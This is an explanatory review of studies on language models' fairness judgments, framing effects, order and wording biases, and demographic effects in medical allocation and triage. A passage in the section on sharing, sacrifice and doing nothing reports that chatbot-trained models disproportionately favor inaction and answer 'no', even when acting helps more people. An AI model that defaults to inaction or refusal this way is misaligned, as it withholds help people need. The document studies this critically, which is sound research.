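The story is also less like disaster relief than it sounds. The researchers drew the values at random, so this refugee values a blanket at $46, a tent at $8 and a water container at $5. The prompt does not mention whether anyone is injured, has children or has lost their home. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their standards leave out need, merit and prior disadvantage. The results therefore cannot show whether a model would accept less so that someone worse off could have more, or whether it would let a person who had rescued the supplies keep a larger share.

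Telling the model what kind of person it was had larger effects. When told it was "a generous person", Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 35% of maximin shares instead of none, but its acceptance of shares worth at least half of the total fell from 100% to 37%. Both changes make sense, since a generous person might settle for less and also refuse to take too much. Han and colleagues nevertheless describe the effects of such personas as inconsistent, because acceptance rose for some kinds of share and fell for others. When Phi-4-14B saw only its own goods, telling it that it was "a selfish person" cut its acceptance of proportional shares from 100% to 3%. A persona, unlike a change from pirates to siblings, changes what the claimant cares about, so a different answer is unsurprising.

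### Why the question matters more than the story

Three of the models wrote out their reasoning, which gives some evidence of the standards they applied. Han and colleagues used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to identify the main standard in each of the 4,500 answers.

| What the model saw and decided | Most common standard |
|---|---|
| Own share only, acceptable or not | Proportional share (75% to 100% of answers) |
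| All shares, acceptable or not | Proportional share (28% to 47%) |
| All shares and the others' values, acceptable or not | Envy-freeness (56% to 95%) |
| All shares, keep or swap | The claimant's own payoff (65% to 97%) |

The last row leaves out envy-free divisions, for which the models usually reasoned about envy whichever question they were answering.

The swap question makes the calculation fairly obvious, because a claimant who wants the most valuable share only has to find the highest number. The acceptability question leaves open what would be enough, so the model has to choose a standard. If the prompt gives only the model's own share and the total, a quarter of the total is an easy standard to choose. If the prompt also gives the other shares, the model can compare them with its own.

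Changing the pirates to siblings affects none of these calculations. The goods have new owners or new names, but the prompt still lists the same kinds of values and calls for the same decision. This fits what Cookson and colleagues found when models divided goods among others.

The layout of the prompt may explain part of the shift from proportional shares to envy-freeness. In the published examples, the prompt that shows the other pirates' values no longer states the total value of the treasure. To check whether its share is worth a quarter of the total, the model would have to add up its values for all four shares, but it can compare its share with the others directly from the figures in the prompt.

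Models were less likely to approve when Han and colleagues changed a word or two of the acceptability question, either replacing "acceptable" with "fair" or asking about the whole allocation instead of the model's own share. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" had less effect on the more advanced reasoning models. Such edits can change what the model has to judge. Participants had similarly distinguished between an acceptable share and a division that was fair to the whole crew.

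The analysis of the written reasoning has weaknesses. GPT-OSS-120B labeled the reasoning after being shown which question the model had answered and which standard the division met, and this may have influenced its labels. Han and colleagues checked the labels with DeepSeek-R1, which chose the same label 77.5% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 had written a third of the answers, and another third came from DeepSeek-70B, a smaller model trained to imitate it.

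Some of the labels are hard to tell apart. A model deciding whether to swap may compare its share with each of the others. This comparison looks like a test for envy if the model finds nothing better, but like concern for its own payoff if it finds a share worth $28 more. This may be why envy-free divisions seem to be an exception. The evidence that models do different calculations for the two questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they change their idea of fairness. The written reasoning may also not be what produced the answer, as with the kidney decisions.

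### Training on people's answers

Han and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4-14B and Gemma 3 27B on 1,190 of the human answers and tested them on 310 answers to other questions. Phi-4-14B's overall agreement with people rose from 46% to 73%, but it did not learn to tell acceptable shares from unacceptable ones. In versions 2 and 4, it mostly answered "no" before training and always answered "yes" afterwards. This raised its agreement from 27% to 79% in version 2 and from 6% to 64% in version 4 because most people had said "yes".

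Han and colleagues suspect that the human dataset was too small to teach the models anything better, and they don't rule out fine-tuning. Training also didn't reliably help with the swap question. Phi-4-14B improved in version 3 but got worse in version 5. Gemma 3 27B's agreement with people fell from 70% to 16% in version 3 and from 58% to 18% in version 5.

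## The effect of describing outcomes as lives saved or lives lost

People and models can reasonably answer differently when asked whether a share is acceptable and whether to swap it, because these are different questions. Changing an answer is harder to defend when only the description of the outcome has changed. For example, an official can describe the same program as one that saves 200 of 600 people or as one in which 400 of them die.

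### The disease problem

The best-known test of this effect is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They told students at two North American universities that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read the programs' outcomes described in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described in terms of deaths.

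| Description | Safe program | Risky program | Chose safe | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so the safe program is the same in both rows. The risky program is also the same in both, because everyone survives exactly when nobody dies. On average, it saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people and loses 2/3 × 600 = 400, just as the safe program does. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either program, so neither choice is a mistake in itself. The problem is that the preference depends on the description. Support for the safe program differed by 50 percentage points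 between the groups.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and that each additional life changes the judgment less than the one before. If saving 600 people seems less than three times as good as saving 200, a one-third chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. If 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400, a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain deaths. People therefore tend to prefer the certain option when outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

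### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

The safe program's description, "200 people will be saved," does not mention the other 400, while the risky program's description accounts for everyone. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that many people read the number as a minimum. On that reading, "200 will be saved" means that between 200 and 600 people survive, and "400 will die" means that no more than 200 do. People who read the numbers this way have a good reason to choose the safe program under the first description and reject it under the second.

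Mandel tested this with a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. When asked what the number in the safe option meant, 64% of participants chose "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The description affected choices only among people who had read the number as a minimum. When Mandel stated the safe option in full, saying that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, only 24% chose "at least" and the framing effect disappeared.

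Other researchers still find an effect with more precise wording. In another of Mandel's experiments, adding "exactly" reduced the difference between the two descriptions from 32 points to 16, but the groups had about 38 people each and the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the procedure in *Exactly* with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included. They also report results from a colleague who uses "exactly" in his classes. Among 250 students, 63% chose to save 200 lives for certain, but 25% chose to let 400 people die for certain.

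*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that adding the missing half of the safe option's description changes the effect radically. But *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* confirmed, in a fairly representative sample of US adults, that some effect remains even when both options are fully described. A poster by DeKay (2024) reports that researchers can change both the size and the direction of the effect by pairing different descriptions. People do respond to whether they read about gains or losses, but the 50-point difference depends partly on the original wording, so it is not a fixed human standard to compare models with.

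### Six models and four risky choices

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, November 2026) reports 11,519 choices by six models from 2024 and 2025. The four scenarios concern 600 people in a disease outbreak, a reserve fund of $600,000, 600 units of city equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option always keeps a third of what is at risk, and the risky option keeps everything or nothing. The chance of keeping everything is one in three for the outbreak and the storm, and somewhere between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire.

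The original versions describe the outbreak and the fund in terms of gains, and the storm and the wildfire in terms of losses. Mirrored versions reverse this, so each topic appears in both wordings. The researchers also used two paraphrases of each original scenario and ran every version 30 times under each of four conditions. In one condition, the model chose immediately. In the other three, it could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case.

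The table leaves out the paraphrases. The gap is the percentage-point drop in the share of safe choices when the scenario described losses instead of gains, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
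| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, every model chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, as people do. The size of this gap differed between the original wording and the paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

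### What reading more information did

In every model, the gap was smaller with two cards than with none, but it could have shrunk even if the models were just as sensitive to wording as before. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, such as a two-week delay or unknown side effects. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time, so more reasons for caution could mainly change their choices under loss wording.

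The cards also described outcomes both as lives saved and as lives lost. For the outbreak, the benefits card lists 200 people saved and the worst-case card lists 400 people not saved. A model that read both would have the complete description that the scenario left out. However, reading both cards cannot explain most of the change in GPT-4.1, which opened the benefits card in only 12% of runs when it could read two cards. It usually chose the reliability and worst-case cards, which do not show how many people the safe option would save.

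The change in task format may also have contributed, because models without cards answered in one step, while those with cards first had to choose what to read. From two cards to four, where the format was the same, the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but rose by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided to treat a gap as small only if its whole confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 combinations of model and number of cards, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met this standard.

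In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario, where the safe option meant that 400 people would die for certain. With cards, the two models chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs in this scenario, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The mention of death or the resemblance to the famous disease problem could explain the difference.

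### Why the student results are hard to compare

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards in each. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. This gap of about 19 points is smaller than the gap any model showed without cards, but the student and model gaps are not comparable.

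Every student first answered the outbreak and fund scenarios in gain wording, then the storm and wildfire scenarios in loss wording. None saw the mirrored versions. Students may have been more willing to gamble with equipment and forest than with lives, whatever the wording. They may also have become tired, as they opened at most one card in 28% of the earlier decisions and 54% of the later ones.

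The difference was not clear when students had read more cards. But students chose how much to read, and those who read four cards may approach such decisions differently from those who read none. The survey therefore cannot show whether information reduces the effect of wording on people.

### Advice that names success or failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tested a rewording closer to what people might write to a chatbot. In one example, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One prompt gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance that it will not. The model must answer yes, no or uncertain.

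The researchers tested seven models on 240 such scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal matters, each with four probabilities of success from 20% to 80%. They compared each model's answers to the two wordings of the same scenario at the same probability. The recommendation differed between the wordings in 2,153 of the 6,644 complete comparisons, or 32.4%.

| Change from gain wording to loss wording | Groups | Share of changes |
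|---|---|---|
| From "uncertain" to "no" | 1,301 | 60% |
| From "yes" to "uncertain" | 681 | 32% |
| Other changes involving "uncertain" | 129 | 6% |
| Between "yes" and "no" | 42 | 2% |

Direct reversals occurred in only 0.63% of all groups. Most changes were between a definite recommendation and "uncertain", and at least 92% of them made the advice less favorable under loss wording.

Loss wording made these models more cautious, but it makes people take more risks in the disease problem. The two findings are compatible because the choices differ. In the disease problem, both options involve deaths, and only the gamble offers a chance that nobody dies. In the advice prompts, only the proposed action has a stated chance of failure, and mentioning that chance makes the action look worse.

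The share of changed recommendations ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. It was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues did not ask people for advice on the same scenarios, so there is no human figure for comparison. The 50-point difference in the disease problem is between two groups' choices, while the 32.4% is the share of matched prompt pairs in which the recommendation changed.

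### Ordinary variation and a standard wording

A model may change its recommendation even when it receives the same prompt twice. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and ran each version three times with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two runs disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same, and 34.3% of the time when one used gain wording and the other used loss wording. Random variation accounts for only a small part of the effect.

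They then tried two remedies on the same scenarios. In the first, they told the model to work out the chances of both success and failure and to base its advice on those. In the second, they replaced the probability statement with a standard sentence giving both numbers, such as a 60% chance that the action would lead to a positive outcome and a 40% chance that it would not.

| Prompt | Recommendations that changed |
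|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% |
| Instruction to consider both probabilities | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities in a standard sentence | 6.7% |

The standard sentence worked because it made the two prompts identical, so the result does not show that the model became less sensitive to wording. The remaining 6.7% is about as much disagreement as repeated runs of one prompt produce. The instruction is a better test of whether models can correct for the wording themselves, and two-thirds of the changes remained under it.

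Restating probabilities is still a practical safeguard. For example, a hospital could give every patient's chances of survival and death in the same order. This would make the advice more consistent but not necessarily better, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because a model can give the same bad advice every time.

### Whether models answer from memory

The disease problem is so widely published that a model may have learned the problem and its usual results in training. It could then reproduce the human pattern without any general tendency to gamble when outcomes are described as losses. It could also recognize the test and give the same answer under both descriptions.

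*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The test used the textbook problem and a newly written scenario about a fictional logistics failure, which had the same structure. In half of the conditions, the prompt also named the psychological experiment. The table shows the model's rate of choosing the safe option under gain wording minus its rate under loss wording, in percentage points.

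| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease problem | 2 | 62 |
| Invented scenario | 2 | 79 |

When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model almost always chose the safe option, whatever the wording. Naming the experiment produced a larger framing effect than Tversky and Kahneman found in people. The effect was at least as large in the new scenario, so the model was not just repeating the published percentages. But it may have learned how participants in a framing experiment are supposed to answer, and answered that way. Because there was only one scenario of each kind, the difference between 62 and 79 may have little to do with the textbook problem being famous.

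Chandramouli and Gernand's prompts told models that they were participants in a decision-making study, and this result raises the question of whether that phrase affected their answers. It may not have, since the prompts did not name framing and the models were different. Running the same scenarios without the phrase would test this.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) found a different sign of familiarity in Jev, a 2026 model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev's choices barely depended on the wording. In the original problem, it chose the safe option in 100% of answers under gain wording and 97% under loss wording, and in an edited version it always chose the safe option. But loss wording raised the probability it gave the gamble by 34 points in the original and lowered it by 11 in the edited version. The humanlike shift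 towards the gamble appeared only in the familiar problem, although there was only one edited scenario and something else about it could explain the difference. The wording could affect a system that ranked options by these probabilities even if Jev's first choice never changed.

Memory can't explain all the evidence, because Zhang and colleagues found changes across 240 scenarios written for their study. Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to give general protection either. However, when Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave newly written gambles for money to 20 models and 360 people in the US, reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to whether a gamble involved gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded strongly, and more than people did. The sizes of these effects can be compared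 fairly because people and models chose between the same gambles.

However, the gambles differ from the disease problem in two ways. Ge and colleagues counted a model as consistent if its choice reversed when gains became losses, which suggests that the loss versions involved losing money rather than describing the same outcome differently. One option in each pair also seems to have had a better expected payoff, so a model could calculate a best answer, whereas the two options in the disease problem have the same expected outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro was consistent in these gambles but changed its recommendation in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' groups.

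None of these studies tested the strongest general-purpose models from the second half of 2026, so it is unclear how much those models' answers still depend on the wording.

### From programs to claimants

In the disease problem, both programs serve the same 600 anonymous people, and the choice is how much risk to take. An allocator with 12 doses for two villages must instead decide who gets them. Sending 4 doses to village A and 8 to village B can be described as 8.4 expected survivors among the 16 patients or as 7.6 expected deaths. Neither description makes this split a certainty or any other split a gamble, so Tversky and Kahneman's explanation gives little reason to expect the allocator to choose a different split when the wording changes.

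The findings on advice are more relevant, since a medical record can give a patient's chance of survival or chance of death, and the choice can make the same treatment look more or less impressive. For example, a dose might raise the chance of survival from 0 to 0.3 in village A and from 0.3 to 0.9 in village B. The same dose cuts the risk of death by 30% in A, from 1 to 0.7, and by 86% in B, from 0.7 to 0.1. The first description might lead a model to emphasize that A's patients gain their only chance of survival, and the second might lead it to emphasize the much larger percentage reduction in B.

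It is hard to predict which claimant loss wording would favor, because a high risk of death can be a sign of need, which would raise a patient's priority, or of a poor prognosis, which would lower it. Its effect may be largest for patients with poor odds. In Zhang and colleagues' study, loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but by 0.11 when the chance was 80%. These experiments do not show how models respond when a question reverses yes and no, or asks about withholding treatment instead of giving it.

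One version of the disease problem is closer to an allocation problem because it explains that only 200 vaccines are available. Mandel cites an experiment by Jou and colleagues in which people given this explanation chose the same way under both descriptions. When Mandel asked other participants what the numbers in this version meant, 71% took "200 saved" to mean at most 200, and 64% took "400 die" to mean at least 400. These readings are equivalent, unlike the common readings of the original problem. Researchers could give models the same version to see whether the explanation makes their choices more consistent too.

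## Social details, order of options and answer wording

When two patients need a treatment equally and would benefit from it equally, need and total benefit favor neither, and equality suggests drawing lots. A model that has to name one patient must base its choice on something else, such as the patients' race or job, their order in the prompt, or the wording of the possible answers.

### Equal patients with different backgrounds

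The GPT-5 chat model that disfavored donors and surgeons was in this position because every prompt described the two patients as medically equal. For that study, published in August 2026, Gandhi and Balas created 8,748 imaginary patients from every combination of the eight social and demographic details. They then shuffled the patients into pairs for each of seven scenarios, which produced the 30,618 choices.

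The results are odds ratios. The odds of selection are the chance that the model chooses a patient divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 50% means odds of 1 and 80% means odds of 4. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when one detail changes and everything else stays the same. A ratio of 1 means the detail makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it makes the model less likely to choose the patient.

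| Detail of the patient | Compared with | Odds ratio | Change in chance of selection, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 16.5 | +30.7 |
| Black | White | 8.1 | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | 4.8 | +12.8 |
| Non-binary | Man | 3.7 | +10.0 |
| Woman | Man | 2.4 | +6.8 |
| Disheveled | Casually dressed | 1.9 | +3.8 |
| Unemployed | Hourly worker | 0.68 | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 |
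| Large public following | Not publicly known | 0.15 | −16.1 |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 0.12 | −19.4 |
| High-status occupation | Hourly worker | 0.06 | −19.5 |

The last column starts from a 50% chance and averages over the two positions a patient can have in the prompt. These changes are much smaller than the odds ratios seem to imply. Multiplying the odds by 8.1 should raise a 50% chance to 89%, a gain of 39 points, but the gain for Black patients was only 16.3 points. It was smaller because the model also had a strong position preference, a tendency to choose an option because of where it is in the list.

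### The patient listed first

The first-listed patient was chosen 76.6% of the time overall, and between 61% and 87% depending on the scenario. Because the order was random, a model unaffected by it would have picked the first patient about half the time.

Researchers usually correct for order effects by averaging over both orders. Suppose a model chooses a patient in 90% of runs when she is listed first and 55% when she is listed second. Her average rate is (90 + 55)/2 = 72.5%. Her details account for the 22.5 points above 50%, and her position moves the rate by 17.5 points in either direction. A researcher who always listed her first would report 90% and overstate the effect of her details as 40 points.

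A second example shows why the odds ratios and the percentage points differ. Suppose a model choosing between two patients with identical descriptions picks the first one 94% of the time, which is odds of about 16 to 1. Adding a detail to one patient's description then multiplies that patient's odds of being picked by 8.

| Position of the patient with the detail | Chance without the detail | Chance with the detail |
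|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 99% |
| Second | 6% | 33% |
| Average | 50% | 66% |

A patient listed first was already almost certain to be chosen, so the detail hardly helps. It helps a patient listed second much more, but not enough to overcome the disadvantage of that position. The average gain is 16 points, about what Gandhi and Balas report for Black patients. The 94% is only an illustration, but the true figure for identical patients was probably well above 76.6%, because the second patient in the actual pairs often had details that the model strongly favored.

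They did not show the language model each pair in both orders. Each imaginary patient appeared in one pair per scenario, and they estimated the balanced figures with a statistical model in which every detail could have a different effect in each position. This was necessary because 13 of the 17 differences they measured depended significantly on position.

Averaging corrects the study's estimate but doesn't help an individual patient, whose name comes either first or second. A hospital could instead ask about each pair twice, once in each order. In the example with rates of 90% and 55%, the model would choose the patient both times in 49.5% of cases and the other patient both times in 4.5%, if the two runs are independent. The answers would differ in the remaining 46%, which the hospital could settle by lottery or refer to a person. Position preference could also contribute to circular rankings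 if the order of each pair decides close comparisons.

When Gandhi and Balas repeated one prompt 30 times in each scenario, the model gave its usual answer 92.9% of the time, and in four of the seven scenarios it gave the same answer every time. The results were therefore not just random variation. But a model that strongly favors options in a particular position can also pass this test, because the options stay in the same order in every repetition.

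### Bias or a correction for disadvantage

One reading of these results is that the model is biased, because changing a patient's race or job should not change the decision when need, prognosis and expected benefit are equal. By this standard, favoring Indigenous patients is as much a fault as favoring White patients would be.

Another reading is that the model corrects for disadvantage. Some ethicists would give priority to people who are worse off in life generally, not just medically, which could include members of groups that have long suffered discrimination. Hospitals, by contrast, have often given faster or better care to rich, famous or well-connected patients.

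The second reading fits most, but not all, of the table. The model chose unemployed patients slightly less often than hourly workers, who are presumably better off. It also treated 30- and 60-year-olds about the same but disfavored 90-year-olds. This age pattern is closer to the "fair innings" view, which holds that people who have already lived a full lifespan have a weaker claim.

Even if a correction is justified, nobody decided how large it should be. This is Gandhi and Balas's main objection, because a hospital can't review or defend a weight that appears nowhere in its rules. The model also scored each patient's priority from 0 to 100, and Indigenous patients scored about 17 points higher than otherwise identical White patients. A clinician could easily mistake this score for a measure of medical urgency.

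The study had no human comparison group, so it does not show whether people would choose differently. In Buckwalter and Peterson's survey, participants preferred to give people of color equal priority rather than disadvantage them because of their lower chance of recovery. But accepting a smaller total benefit to treat a group equally is different from favoring that group when the prospects are already equal.

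Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that not offering the option to draw lots probably exaggerated the effects, since social details and the order of the options could act as tiebreakers. With that option, GPT-5 might usually have left the decision to chance, as newer models did in the kidney cases about blame. The figures come from one model on one day, October 8, 2025, and the preference for disadvantaged groups may be weaker or absent in its successors.

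### Sharing, sacrifice and doing nothing

Models can also prefer an option because it requires no action. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared 285 people from a representative US sample with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on 22 questions. Nine of the questions set self-interest against the good of a group, including whether to save water during a drought and whether to donate to people in greater need (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The models chose the altruistic option more often than people did.

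This generosity depended heavily on which option was the default. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates their job but helps many people by doing it, so staying is both altruistic and the default. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. A model will therefore tend to seem more altruistic in a test where more questions make the generous option the default.

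The 13 other questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing or allow an assisted suicide. People preferred inaction in these dilemmas, and the models preferred it more strongly, even when acting would help more people. Preferring inaction is not always a mistake, since taking a ventilator from a patient can seem worse than failing to provide one. Buckwalter and Peterson's participants rejected policies that allowed a hospital to take equipment from patients. The models' preference is harder to defend in the questions on altruism, where people's willingness to help did not depend on whether helping required action.

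In an allocation decision, the default may simply be to leave supplies where they are. If the 12 doses for the two flooded villages are in a storeroom in village B, an official could ask whether to send 8 to A or leave them all in B. A model that favors inaction would be more likely to leave the doses in B, but it would favor A if the storeroom were there. Researchers could test this by changing only the storeroom's location.

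### When "yes" becomes "no"

Someone who thinks it is right to share a relief package should answer "yes" when asked whether to share it and "no" when asked whether to keep it all, because both questions are about the same decision. A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself, and a researcher who asked only one of them would not notice.

Cheung and colleagues found such contradictions in the models, using everyday dilemmas adapted from an online forum. People's answers to opposite versions of a question differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models tended to answer "no" to both versions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a preference for "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing the labels A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent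 to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

Chatbot training may cause the preference for "no" and inaction. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one trained further as a chatbot, and one trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed this preference strongly. This evidence for an effect of training is more direct than any for the models' reluctance to penalize smokers, because nobody has tested that reluctance in the same model before and after training. However, it comes from only one family of models and does not identify which part of chatbot training might be responsible.

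### Word, position and verdict in newer models

Cheung and colleagues tested models from 2024. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, followed up with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models from 2025 and 2026, using 20 dilemmas on topics such as redistribution and sacrificing one person to save others. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action in some questions, and whether they opposed it in others.

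Apart from its opinion, a model may answer "yes" to such a question because it favors the word "yes", the answer that comes first in the prompt, or affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these causes by reversing the order of the answers and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The table shows each preference for three models without reasoning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Negative figures mean a preference for "no", for the last answer or for the negative verdict.

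| Model | Total difference between "approve" and "oppose" questions | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Preference for affirming, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models strongly favored the word "no" and the last answer, although these results rest on incomplete sets of responses. With neutral labels, neither showed a clear preference for affirming or denying. Reversing the question seems to have almost no effect on GPT-5.6-Luna, but with neutral labels it often affirmed whatever the question proposed. In ordinary yes-or-no questions, a bias against the word "yes" may have canceled out this preference. A researcher who only reversed the question would have rated GPT-5.6-Luna among the most consistent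 models.

These effects were largest when a model did not lean clearly either way. Huang describes them with a formula in which θ is how far the model leans for or against an action, on a scale from −1 to 1, *m* is the size of the shift caused by the wording, and *s* is how gradually the model's answers change as θ changes. The chance of endorsing the action is σ((θ + *m*)/*s*) under one wording and σ((θ − *m*)/*s*) under the other, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*). If *m* and *s* are both 0.2, a model with θ at 0 endorses the action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. If θ is 0.8, the rates are 99% and 95%.

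A choice between two patients with equal need and equal prospects is close to a tie by design, which may be why order had such a large effect on GPT-5's decisions. This suggests that order matters less when one patient has a much stronger claim. A test made up of such easy cases can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

No single correction would work for every model. In the yes-or-no questions, the two Gemini models favored the first answer, while the Claude models with a sizable position preference favored the last. Changing the labels could also reverse the direction within one model. Reasoning reduced some effects but not others. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's total difference 0.70 closer to zero. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost lost its position preference but kept its word preference. More reasoning lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirming from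 0.42 to 0.22.

Letting models answer in their own words worked better. Huang asked them what they would do, without offering fixed answers, and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a definite decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies, and they agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both classified. The decisions also correlated strongly with the models' separate ratings of each course of action, typically at 0.87. In an allocation test, free answers would also let a model propose a lottery or a division that the researchers had not listed.

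### Rescues and crashes

Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, studied dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes fail and the model must decide whom to spare. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences in these dilemmas do not hold up, because the way the options were presented had influenced the results.

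A more recent study may have the same weakness. Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, collected 50,400 answers from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. In one dilemma, a boat has room for only one of three people in the water, and the model is given little information about them beyond a label such as their age, race or style of dress. The models tended to save people labeled "Black", "disabled", "good-looking" and "modest". The open models favored Black and disabled people more strongly than the commercial ones.

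The models' choices about whom to harm were less consistent. When they had to throw someone out of a sinking balloon, they mostly picked people in luxury clothes and 70-year-olds, but when they had to hit someone with a car, they mostly picked modestly dressed people and 8-year-olds. No obvious moral principle explains this reversal, but the order of the options might. The published lists of labels run from "8" to "70" and from "modest" to "luxury", so the models mostly picked the last item in each list for the balloon and the first for the car. Xu and colleagues did not vary the wording of their prompts. If the prompts kept the order of the published lists, the study cannot show whether the models chose based on the people described or their position in the list.

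### Gender and race in emergency triage

In emergency triage, a model usually rates one patient at a time, so it doesn't compare patients and their order can't affect the result. Researchers can change a patient's gender or race, keep the symptoms the same, and see whether the urgency rating changes. Unlike in the GPT-5 test, these details may be medically relevant. For example, sex can affect how likely a disease is, so a different rating is not necessarily an error.

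*EQUITRIAGE* used 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston hospital's records. The two versions in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The table shows how often each model gave the two versions different urgency levels and which version it rated as less urgent. The figures for women and men are calculated from the published ratios. The last column shows how often the levels differed after the researchers removed names, ages and genders from both versions.

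| Model | Levels differed | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Levels differed with identities removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash disadvantaged women, while Nemotron 3 Super slightly disadvantaged men. GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral Small 3.2 did not clearly favor either. DeepSeek's difference was largest for chest pain, where it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10.

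The last column suggests that much of the disagreement has nothing to do with gender. With the identities removed, the two versions should contain the same text, so any remaining differences are probably random variation. Differences were about as common as before, or more common, in DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, but almost all of them disappeared in Gemini. The better evidence of gender bias in DeepSeek is therefore the imbalance between women and men, which disappeared when the researchers removed the identities.

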